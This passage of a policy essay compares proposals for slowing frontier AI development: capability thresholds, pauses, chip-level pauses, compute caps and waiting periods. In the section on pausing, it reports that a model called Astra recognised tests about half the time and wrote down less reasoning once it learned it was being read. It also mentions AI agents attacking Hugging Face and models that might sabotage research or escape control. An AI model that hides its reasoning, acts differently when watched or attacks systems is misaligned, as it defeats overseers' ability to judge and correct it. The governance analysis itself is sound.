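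Under the third, every frontier company would give independent evaluators roughly an employee's level of access, so they can check whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described. Diario TI compares this to banking supervision. Outside evaluation would address a weakness of OpenAI's framework, in which the company's own staff review the evidence.

The fourth is a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI. It includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help develop the next ones.

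Amodei's fifth principle, pacing the frontier, would turn the if-then commitment into law. Once a model reached a capability threshold, the government would stop its developer from training or deploying it unless safety and security had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests the US government's existing centre for AI standards. Suppose the agency decides that a model able to break into well-defended company networks is dangerous in the wrong hands. It might require the developer to show that foreign spies could not steal the model, and that the developer's monitors would notice if the model began an attack by itself. Even a developer with good intentions would have to wait until it could show both.

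The second principle already lets the government block dangerous models, but the fifth seems to shift the burden of proof. Under the second, officials must find that a particular model poses an unacceptable risk, whereas under the fifth, the absence of adequate safeguards is enough to block a model that has reached the threshold. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the fifth as a set of standards that rise with a model's ability. The shift in the burden of proof would matter most in unclear cases, which are likely to be common.

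Amodei prefers this rule to a cap on companies' computing power. A cap restrains careful and careless developers equally, while a threshold rewards the developer that solves its safety problems first. The rule is harder to apply to training, though, because the agency would have no finished model to test.

He gives no values for the thresholds, and no account of his essay or OpenAI's statement includes a starting date. The table compares the gaps in the three proposals.

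| | Alaga and Schuett | OpenAI | Amodei's fifth principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers or officials measure | Dangerous abilities | Perplexity and other evaluations | Capability, by measures still to be chosen |
| Where the threshold lies | Open | Open | Open; an agency would decide |
| What a developer must show to go on | That it has reached safety thresholds, which are open | Adequate safeguards, starting with monitorability | Safety and security to match the model's ability |
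| Who enforces the rule | Anyone from the public to a regulator, depending on the version | Open | The government |
| What happens to a developer that ignores it | Depends on the version | Open | The government blocks training or deployment |

Amodei's proposal has the fewest gaps, mainly because he names an enforcer. He also wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and he doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's lobbying may not match Amodei's position. According to Diario TI, TechCrunch recalled a draft law from the company, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws.

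Anthropic has applied a small version of the fifth principle to itself. According to Mynavi News, it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and it will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient by then. This is an if-then commitment with a date, but Anthropic will decide what is sufficient.

### Why thresholds appeal

Supporters argue, first, that thresholds restrict development only when a model is dangerous. A general halt would stop developers with harmless models as well as a developer whose model can design a virus. Thresholds would never affect most companies, and would affect a frontier developer only when its model could do something alarming. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a related case for pacing, which means going faster when security and resilience are good and slower when they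 are not. He thinks that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that a driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, even if he knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than he thinks. Westover is criticizing a similar proposal, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, but the objection applies to any threshold close to the danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly addressed this problem with early-warning tests, and a regulator could use a wider margin. But widening the margin makes the threshold more like a pause, because it stops more models that would have turned out to be harmless. A margin also doesn't help with abilities that nobody thought to test for.

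The benefits of AI also continue under a threshold. Amodei hopes for cures for major diseases and less poverty, and he says that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. This argument is strong but often overstated. The Future of Life Institute's pause would have left existing products on the market, and Rodriguez argues that people have barely begun to use what today's models can do. So during a pause, people would miss only the additional benefits of the models that developers would have built in the meantime, and they would miss the same benefits under a threshold that nobody can meet.

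Shared thresholds also protect cautious companies. A developer that holds back while its rivals release better models loses customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If everyone has to meet the same conditions, a company loses much less by meeting them. Amodei thinks that good practices can also spread without rules. He says that when recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the rival soon becomes more interested in it. But he no longer relies on this alone. A single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public, so he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. OpenAI's version is voluntary, so it protects cautious companies only if their competitors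 also adopt it.

The last argument, timing, most favours writing criteria in advance. Before a test, no company knows whose model will fail, so all of them have some reason to accept a fair rule. Afterwards, the company whose model failed may have spent billions of dollars on it, and its managers will easily believe that the threshold was too strict. Governments face a similar temptation when they are in a hurry. Leicht warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version of pacing later if nobody works out a better one now. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, want the United States to prepare with measures that it will not much regret if the risks prove overblown. They think the right preparation might let it manage the risks of automated AI research while AI advances faster and spreads more widely than it does today.

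All of this requires someone to write the rule fairly soon. An outline that leaves the threshold to be set later has few of the advantages of an early rule, because the companies will set it when they already know roughly how their next models will score.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and developers can build it safely. He thinks the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and monitor their models, and that with the right choices they can make the risks "very small". He compares the opposing view to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

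The argument about authoritarian states has to depend on how long a delay lasts, since Amodei's own thresholds would delay American companies too. He says American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six or seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely behind American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the United States might keep more of its lead than people expect. This weakens the case against a short pause, but does little to weaken the case against a pause of many years. Lifland thinks safety requires a pause that long, which is why he wants an agreement with China. Amodei would face the same problem if American developers took several years to meet the agency's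 thresholds. He hopes to limit it by restricting China's access to advanced chips and to data centres abroad.

Amodei's case depends most on his belief that AI can be safe, because a threshold makes sense only if developers can eventually meet it. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but he does not think this shows that superintelligence can be safe too. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he has not said what evidence would convince the company of that.

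## The case for pausing first

Supporters of a pause doubt that anyone can yet say what evidence would show that a superhuman AI system is safe. They want to stop the most advanced development first and then set the conditions for resuming it, when no company has a launch date to meet.

### Why stop before the criteria exist

In the melanoma trial, the hospital could compare the tool's answers with biopsies, but no equivalent check exists for a system more capable than the people examining it. Examiners can watch how it behaves in tests and read the reasoning it writes down, but both methods are getting less reliable. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's model Astra could recognize a test about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after learning that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.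 A rule that blocks only models that fail a test would have allowed the release.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, say that the field is on track to build superintelligence with "little to no understanding of how these systems function". They expect loss of control by default. Many researchers would reject that forecast, but the argument for pausing requires only that loss of control is a serious possibility and that no existing test can rule it out.

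A government that bans a harmless model can lift the ban a year later, but if it allows a model that escapes human control, it may never get a chance to correct the error. So even a small chance of the second mistake could outweigh a large chance of the first. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as if an uncertain deadline were the earliest one possible. This argument depends on people being able to undo a mistaken halt, which opponents dispute.

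Competition is another reason not to write the criteria during a race. A company that expects to launch a model next month will resist any threshold the model might fail, and many of the people with the expertise to write good thresholds work at such companies. Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. A pause would remove the pressure of the next launch, but companies whose research has stopped would lobby for an easy exit condition.

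Waiting may also make a pause harder to enforce. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because AI models already help to build their successors, going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous ability should take less time than going from 60% to 80%. If governments let capabilities rise further before pausing, a group that breaks the rules needs less progress to reach that ability and can make it faster. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for keeping the option to restrain AI, and lists what a ban on large training runs would require. Governments would have to move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would undermine the ban. They couldn't improvise any of this in an emergency. Barnett and Scher call the necessary equipment, laws and institutions an "Off Switch", and think that even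 people who don't want a halt should want the ability to order one. This seems to me the hardest part of their case to reject, because building the switch doesn't commit anyone to using it.

Some critics think the warnings have already failed. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after the 2023 letter, humanity has survived and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This is a fair point against anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is weak evidence about much stronger systems. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face a month after the article appeared.

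### What would stop, and until when

The proposals differ considerably in what they would halt. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a global pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in TIME after the November 2024 US election. Under it, countries would stop potentially unsafe training only once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists a temporary pause as the first and simplest of four options. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's September 2026 bill to ban superintelligence would also temporarily pause advanced AI development.

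| Proposal | What stops | Who enforces it | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of very large general models, or of any expected to exceed GPT-4 | Governments, under a treaty with sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force | People know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support |
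| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Potentially unsafe training, once AI is too close to escaping control | Signatory governments, which check on one another | No general exit; a developer may proceed by showing that its model's risk is low enough |
| Barnett and Scher's Halt | Development and deployment of frontier AI everywhere | Governments acting together, largely through control of chips | "Justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk |
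| AI Futures Project | Improvement of frontier models, including those used only inside companies | The US government at first, then an international deal | Other measures are in place that allow training to resume |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI development for a time, and superintelligence for good | The US government | Comprehensive federal regulation; no exit for superintelligence |

Most of the conditions in the last column are advance criteria, so people who want a pause first still have to write criteria at some point. They disagree with Amodei and OpenAI about what should happen in the meantime.

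The proposals are much more exact about where a halt begins than about where it ends. PauseAI would cover general models that have more than 10¹² parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) or are trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). MIRI's later draft of an international agreement is stricter. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), it would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare any above 10²² FLOP and get them approved. An inspector could apply either rule. But PauseAI would let work resume when building "provably safe AI becomes possible", and elsewhere it asks for a broad consensus instead. These tests differ, because researchers might agree that a system is safe without being able to prove it, or prove something about a system that turns out not to matter.

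"Justified confidence" is even harder to apply, because Barnett and Scher do not say whose confidence counts or what would justify it. They expect reaching it could take decades, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their plan.

The 2025 statement would be easier to put into practice than it looks. A government could survey researchers and voters once it had decided who counts as a researcher, what to ask and how large a majority is enough. It would then know what people believe about safety, which is useful, but those beliefs may be wrong.

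The treaty is the only proposal in the table with a number for safety. Its example threshold would let a developer go ahead if the risk of losing control of its model were below 0.002% a year, or one in 50,000, which the treaty gives as the level society accepts for nuclear reactors. Public AI safety institutes in several countries would judge whether a developer had met the condition and decide how close to losing control is too close. But nobody knows how to measure a risk that small for an AI model, so a developer might never be able to show that it had met the condition.

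The Sanders–Casar bill and the AI Futures Project's stopgap have the most practical exit conditions, because anyone can check whether a law is in force. But Congress could end the pause by passing a weak law that makes no model safer. Conditions that do concern safety are generally very hard to check.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on a plan that relies less on promises, which they call a "hardwired pause". Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips limited to inference, which means running existing models. The pause would last perhaps ten years. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI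 Apocalypse*.

An inference-only chip restricts some operations that training requires but answering a user's question does not. Some designs go further and build one approved model's structure and internal numbers into the chip. Such chips already exist, but few buyers want hardware for a model that will soon be out of date. Three of the researchers point out in Mint that a pause on new models would make these chips a better investment.

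Replacing the old chips would take time. In the meantime, governments would have to find and register nearly all the training-capable chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Governments would phase out these chips as factories produced more inference-only ones. Researchers who still needed to train models could do so openly in a few internationally governed "scientific preserves".

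The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, and the German firm Zeiss is its only supplier of mirrors for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the final packaging. It concludes that halting production is feasible and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Fithian says that China has probably come closest to making everything at home but still needs foreign components.

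Cheating would also have to happen on an enormous scale to be worthwhile. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. A country that wanted to go well beyond Astra would have to use even more chips for months or years while hiding their purpose, and by his account all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Cheating will gradually become easier as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed, which is partly why the researchers leave the length of the pause open.

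The first few years look like the weakest part of the plan. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years, but warned that engineers could probably convert some existing inference chips to training without much effort. Until better designs are in production, the pause would depend on inspecting the old chips. Fithian concedes that the inspection tools are still in development.

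A halt to training would not freeze capabilities either. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer can get frontier-level results from a smaller model by having it work longer on each problem, answer many times, or act as part of a larger software system. Inference-only chips are made for this kind of work. Holliday suggests letting these chips run only approved models. That would help, but whoever approves a model would need a criterion for what it can do with ten years' worth of additional chips.

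### What a year of pause would achieve

Even if governments manage to stop AI development for a year, whether the risk falls depends on what safety researchers achieve in that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the most explicit account of this dependence.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between an AI that can do all of a laboratory's software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. Without regulation, this period lasts 18 months in the model and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were far lower, at 5 to 10%. In the model, the laboratory doubles its computing power every six months and devotes half of it to improving its AI models, 5%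 to safety research and the rest to customers.

The model includes two kinds of danger. One comes from running an AI system and accumulates for as long as the system runs. The other comes from creating a stronger system and depends on how far capabilities advance, however long the advance takes. During a pause, the first kind continues to accumulate but the second stops. Safety research reduces both kinds in the same proportion, for the current system and all later ones.

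Gan measures danger as a "hazard", the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A total hazard of *H* over the whole period gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to a total of about 1.386. Let *A* be the hazard still ahead, *w* the monthly hazard of standing still with the present system, and *m* the rate at which safety research reduces later hazards. If the laboratory afterwards continues exactly as it would have done, a pause lowers the risk when

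*mA* > *w*.

At the start of the period, *m* is 0.086 (a month of research removes about 8% of all later hazard) and *A* is 1.386, so a month of pause prevents about 0.119 of later hazard. Waiting adds little hazard (*w* is only 0.002) because the early system is not very dangerous, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. Over time *w* rises and *A* shrinks. From about the sixteenth month, a pause makes matters worse because the laboratory is waiting with a dangerous system and has little later hazard left to prevent.

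The table gives the results for a 12-month pause at the start. The 57% and 76% come from putting Gan's numbers into his formula.

| What happens to safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| It takes over the computing power that had gone to improving models | 15% |
| It continues at its usual share | 40% |
| It gets no computing power, and researchers learn half as fast | 57% |
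| It achieves nothing | 76% |

The last two cases matter for the AI Futures Project's stopgap. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. That is simple to check, but it gives up much of what a pause could achieve.

The 40% is an assumption. The AI Futures Project had guessed that figure for another policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treated that policy as if it were a 12-month pause and chose a productivity for safety research that would produce the same figure. His model is therefore not evidence that a pause would nearly halve the risk. It is more useful for showing what would have to be true for a pause to work. Above all, it shows the need to measure how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has done.

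Amodei's complaint that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn from is a claim about *m*. Gan tests a version in which, as systems improve, safety research becomes three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the first month to the ninth. But the gain from waiting is small. A pause that begins in the ninth month lowers the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for one that begins in the first. Pausing too early is safer than pausing too late, at least in this model.

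A pause can lower the total risk and still leave some very dangerous months. Gan also asks whether a regulator could keep the leading companies' combined risk below about 5% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving of the danger takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both limits. At 69%, one workable plan is to devote all computing power to safety research for a year, then resume development with a small share of a much larger supply of computers. This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

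### If rivals carry on

Gan represents the rival country only by that one-year limit on delay, but actual rivals might act less favorably than this assumes. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that pausing would hand China an advantage, and the reply that the two countries could make a deal like those on nuclear weapons, with verification and limits on both sides. Even milder agreements would be difficult. According to AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses is the most feasible agreement with authoritarian governments, joint testing is harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI is harder still.

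Supporters reply that a deal doesn't require trust. Fithian and Holliday assume that each country will pause only if it can verify that the other has. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading companies, where they could read but not change messages, code and records of computer use. They might detect banned research that chip counts would miss. The inspections would also expose each country's most valuable secrets to the other, which is probably why neither will accept them quickly.

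*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses a deal between two countries to pause AI development as a game. Under its assumptions, a country that stops alone is vulnerable, but both countries gain if they stop together. It also finds that if the country behind keeps racing, some domestic limits on the speed of AI development can lower the leading country's own risk while raising the world's.

I think this reply works for a joint pause, but anyone who gives it more or less accepts the objection to pausing alone. PauseAI's position is awkward because its proposal urges individual countries, especially the United States, to pause right now, while the group also warns that a national pause could let "potentially worse actors" build human-level AI first. Lifland prefers an American pause followed by negotiations, which is a bet that countries will reach a deal before the United States loses its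 lead. That bet is better if the United States has already worked out how to verify the deal.

### When development restarts

Chips would normally keep improving during a pause. Nora Belrose, whom PauseAI quotes, notes that computing power per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow sixteenfold in a decade. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, developers could train far stronger models almost immediately, and safety researchers would face a sudden jump instead of a series of smaller steps.

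PauseAI answers that the pause should also cover hardware research, and that nobody should resume until they know how to build safe systems on any hardware. The second part assumes that governments will keep to that condition. If a government gives in to pressure and restarts early, the accumulated chips make its mistake worse. The hardwired pause is a better answer because the world would phase out training-capable chips instead of stockpiling them.

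More chips also make a pause harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Even if both countries comply, their computing power keeps growing, so each year a secret project could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to notice and respond.

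Gan concludes that a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing and the laboratory then uses its additional computers to race through the remaining stages. The risk falls because the most dangerous systems spend less time in operation before the period ends. This depends on the assumption that advancing twice as fast creates only twice as much danger per month. Gan acknowledges that racing ahead after the pause could easily raise the risk if people make more mistakes when they rush.

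### Lost investment and delayed benefits

Even talk of a slowdown can frighten investors. On the Monday after Amodei's first essay on pacing, shares in Nvidia fell 3%, Intel 6% and SoftBank, an OpenAI shareholder, 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But analysts told the newspaper that companies could keep selling their current models during a pause, and one expected no "material slowdown" in growth.

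The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only a few months after releasing a model to recover its cost before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay hurts. Ball was writing about government restrictions on releases, which leave a company with an expensive model that it cannot sell widely. A pause on training that covered everyone would instead keep the models already on the market at the frontier for longer. Companies that sell training chips would not get this benefit. One day's trading and an analyst's view of a short pause are weak evidence about investment in data centres during a ten-year one.

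A halt would delay new medicines and other benefits, a real drawback that Barnett and Scher acknowledge. Supporters try to limit the delay. PauseAI would exempt most narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, and approve some training runs for safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people had to avoid the risks if they wanted the abundance.

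Gan estimates how much of the value of AI services customers would lose. Under the plan with a full year of safety research and an 8% risk of catastrophe, they would lose all of it over the first two years, but only 13% over five. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, another version of the plan would reduce the five-year loss to 4% and leave about the same risk. He gives no special weight to a patient who dies before a new drug arrives. He also leaves out a point in favor of safety research, because he doesn't count the value of services that nobody would receive after a catastrophe.

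### A temporary ban that becomes permanent

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated a 10% to 50% chance of laws that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. This wide range is a personal judgment, but it is plausible that such laws would last. A politician who lifts a ban on something frightening will be blamed if anything goes wrong, while few people will notice the cures that were never developed because of the ban. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the first to warn about superintelligence, has also worried that AI development could become taboo. The possibility of such lasting restrictions undermines the argument that a mistaken halt is easy to reverse.

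PauseAI replies that the conditions for resuming should be clear from the start. That is sensible, but its own condition could keep the ban in place forever if nobody ever builds a provably safe general system. Barnett and Scher think safety might require a halt of several decades, and they rate the risk of locking in a bad political order as only moderate. A fixed term, such as the hardwired pause's ten years, gives people a date to plan for. But governments will still have to decide on that date whether developers know enough to resume, and if they decide that developers don't, they will probably extend the ban.

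## The case for limiting speed without judging safety

A pause needs an exit condition, and Amodei's thresholds require someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Some advocates of slower AI want to avoid both judgements for now and limit something an auditor can measure. Their two main proposals are to cap the computing power a company uses to improve its models and to set a minimum wait before a new model may help build the next one. Either limit would apply to a frontier developer whether or not anyone thought its models were dangerous.

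Both limits apply to AI research because advocates expect the most sudden acceleration there. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models and safety practices, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, progress could accelerate until people can no longer follow it. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and its fastest phase is called an intelligence explosion.

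### Limiting the computing power used for research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for slowing American developers, after what its researchers described as "the better part of a week" of work. The temporary pause was the first. The second is a set of minimum shares for other uses of a company's computers, which leaves little for making models stronger:

1. The company sorts its computing work into categories. The main ones are running models for customers and safety research.
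2. The government sets a minimum share for each, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.
3. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company check the shares.
4. The company publishes all the code and results from its safety share, with limited exceptions.
5. The government measures how quickly capabilities are rising and adjusts the shares.

With these figures, a company with 100,000 identical chips must use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for published safety research. That leaves 5,000 for everything else, including any private work on stronger models.

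The publication rule exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research. An experiment that shows how to make a model follow instructions more reliably may also show how to make it more useful. Auditors don't have to make that distinction under the rule, because a company gains little from a discovery that its competitors can read, and outsiders can spot flagrant abuse. But a useful discovery made with the safety share would reach every developer, including those in countries with no limit.

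For the last step, the researchers suggest a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for. A bad measure would do less damage here than in a capability threshold, because if the score misses a dangerous advance, the threshold does nothing, while the limit on research computing stays in force.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes only a disclosure requirement and a cap on computing power for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and companies would then move computing power out of capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%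 and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Companies would also disclose how much of their customer traffic they train on, presumably because they could otherwise produce training data and report it as serving customers.

A company could also do the forbidden work on computers that the auditor doesn't monitor, perhaps by renting chips through a subsidiary. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, thinks this problem affects almost any limit on what goes into AI research, including limits that aren't defined by computing power. A company could break a waiting period in the same way. So the auditor first needs a nearly complete list of the company's machines, since a percentage means little if nobody knows the total. Lifland rates his confidence in these arguments as "medium".

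According to the August proposals, the US government could start slowing companies with almost no preparation. That may be true of the practical work, but it is unclear whether any agency has the legal power to give such an order, and the companies' lawyers would certainly raise the issue.

### Making a new model wait

The AI Futures Project's third option limits which models may do AI research. The group's best guess at a rule is that companies could use a model for this research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A model that finished training in January could work for customers in February but could not help improve AI until October. The researchers would choose either this rule or the computing shares, not both.

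To check compliance with this rule, the auditor needs the date training ended and records of which model did what. The rule slows research and also delays when a model could sabotage that research or pass its own goals on to the next model. By then, the developer would have had nine months to study the model's behavior.

Amodei's proposed law has a shorter wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes him comparing it to a "control rod", which operators use to slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Amodei accepts some use of AI in AI research. Lifland quotes him as saying that companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, and that the danger lies at the far end of the spectrum, where models build their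 successors without human understanding. He sees the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line between the two.

The wait covers only work that would make future frontier models more capable. A new model could therefore start safety research immediately, and older models could continue with everything else. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. According to The Straits Times, Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

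Exempting safety work is sensible, because the newest model may be the best at finding flaws in itself. But the exemption requires the kind of judgment that the publication rule avoids. If engineers ask the new model to repair a training program and the repair makes training both safer and faster, someone has to decide whether the exemption covers the repair.

Amodei's wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could divide one large improvement into five small ones and argue that none of them was significant. The nine-month rule depends on a completion date rather than a comparison of capabilities, but that date is open to dispute when developers keep adjusting a model after its first version. Under either rule, a researcher could query the public version of the model from a laptop at home.

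### How much time the limits would gain

Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposals, using two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is as good at AI research as the best people and fully automates it. The second, a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
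|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days after each model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days after each model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He also estimated that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low.

These forecasts are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland says the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. He also assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording would exempt small improvements, so the real delay would probably be shorter. No one has tested the forecasts against an actual waiting period. They come from a group that wants AI to slow down, but a group that likes waiting periods had little reason to make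 their benefit look this modest.

An invented example shows how 14 days could achieve more than six weeks. Suppose a developer builds five models in a row, each with help from the one before, and each new model makes research twice as fast. Without limits, the first model takes eight months, the second four, and so on. The table gives the month in which each model is ready with no limit, with a single six-week halt to all work at the start, and with a two-month wait after every model.

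| Model | No limit | One six-week halt | Two-month wait each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Second | 12 | 13.5 | 13 |
| Third | 14 | 15.5 | 16 |
| Fourth | 15 | 16.5 | 18 |
| Fifth | 15.5 | 17 | 19 |

In the last column, the developer finishes the first model in month 8 but must keep using its older one until month 10. In those two months, the developer does a quarter of the work on the second model. The remaining three quarters take three months at the new speed, so the second model is ready in month 13 instead of month 12. The same loss occurs in later rounds.

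The halt delays every model by the same six weeks. The wait delays the early models less, but it delays the fifth by three and a half months. Even a two-week wait would delay the fifth model by a month. The wait also slows development most when progress is fastest. Without a limit, the developer would build the fourth model in one month, which is less than the waiting period. If each model made research only 10% faster, a two-month wait would add less than a week per round. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know in advance how strong recursive self-improvement will be, because the delay from the wait rises and falls with it.

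The halt in the example stops all work, whereas Anthropic continued its research while it postponed pretraining. This difference is the main reason Lifland's estimate of the real delay is a matter of days.

A cap on research computing could gain more time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Under that cap, their example company would have to cut its capabilities research to about a quarter of its previous size. The LessWrong post *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that the period of rapid self-improvement would go about six times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8. This assumes equal cuts to the computing power for experiments, for AI agents that do research and for final training runs. A company that could choose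 where to cut would presumably slow down less.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) considers slower growth in computing power instead of a sudden cut. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system can complete about half the time. In the paper's model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments that need computing power, so halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The paper acknowledges that one assumption is contestable because it rules out the possibility that AI could keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which many people who want a speed limit fear. If software can make up for missing chips, a cap on chips gains less time than the model implies.

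### What people mean by pacing

These proposals are all forms of "pacing", the term used in the July 2026 letter from AI companies' employees. In November 2026, Leicht complained that no one knew what the term meant or how to put it into practice. As a result, opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Leicht compares the general aim to "flattening the curve", the slogan for spreading out infections in an epidemic so that hospitals can cope.

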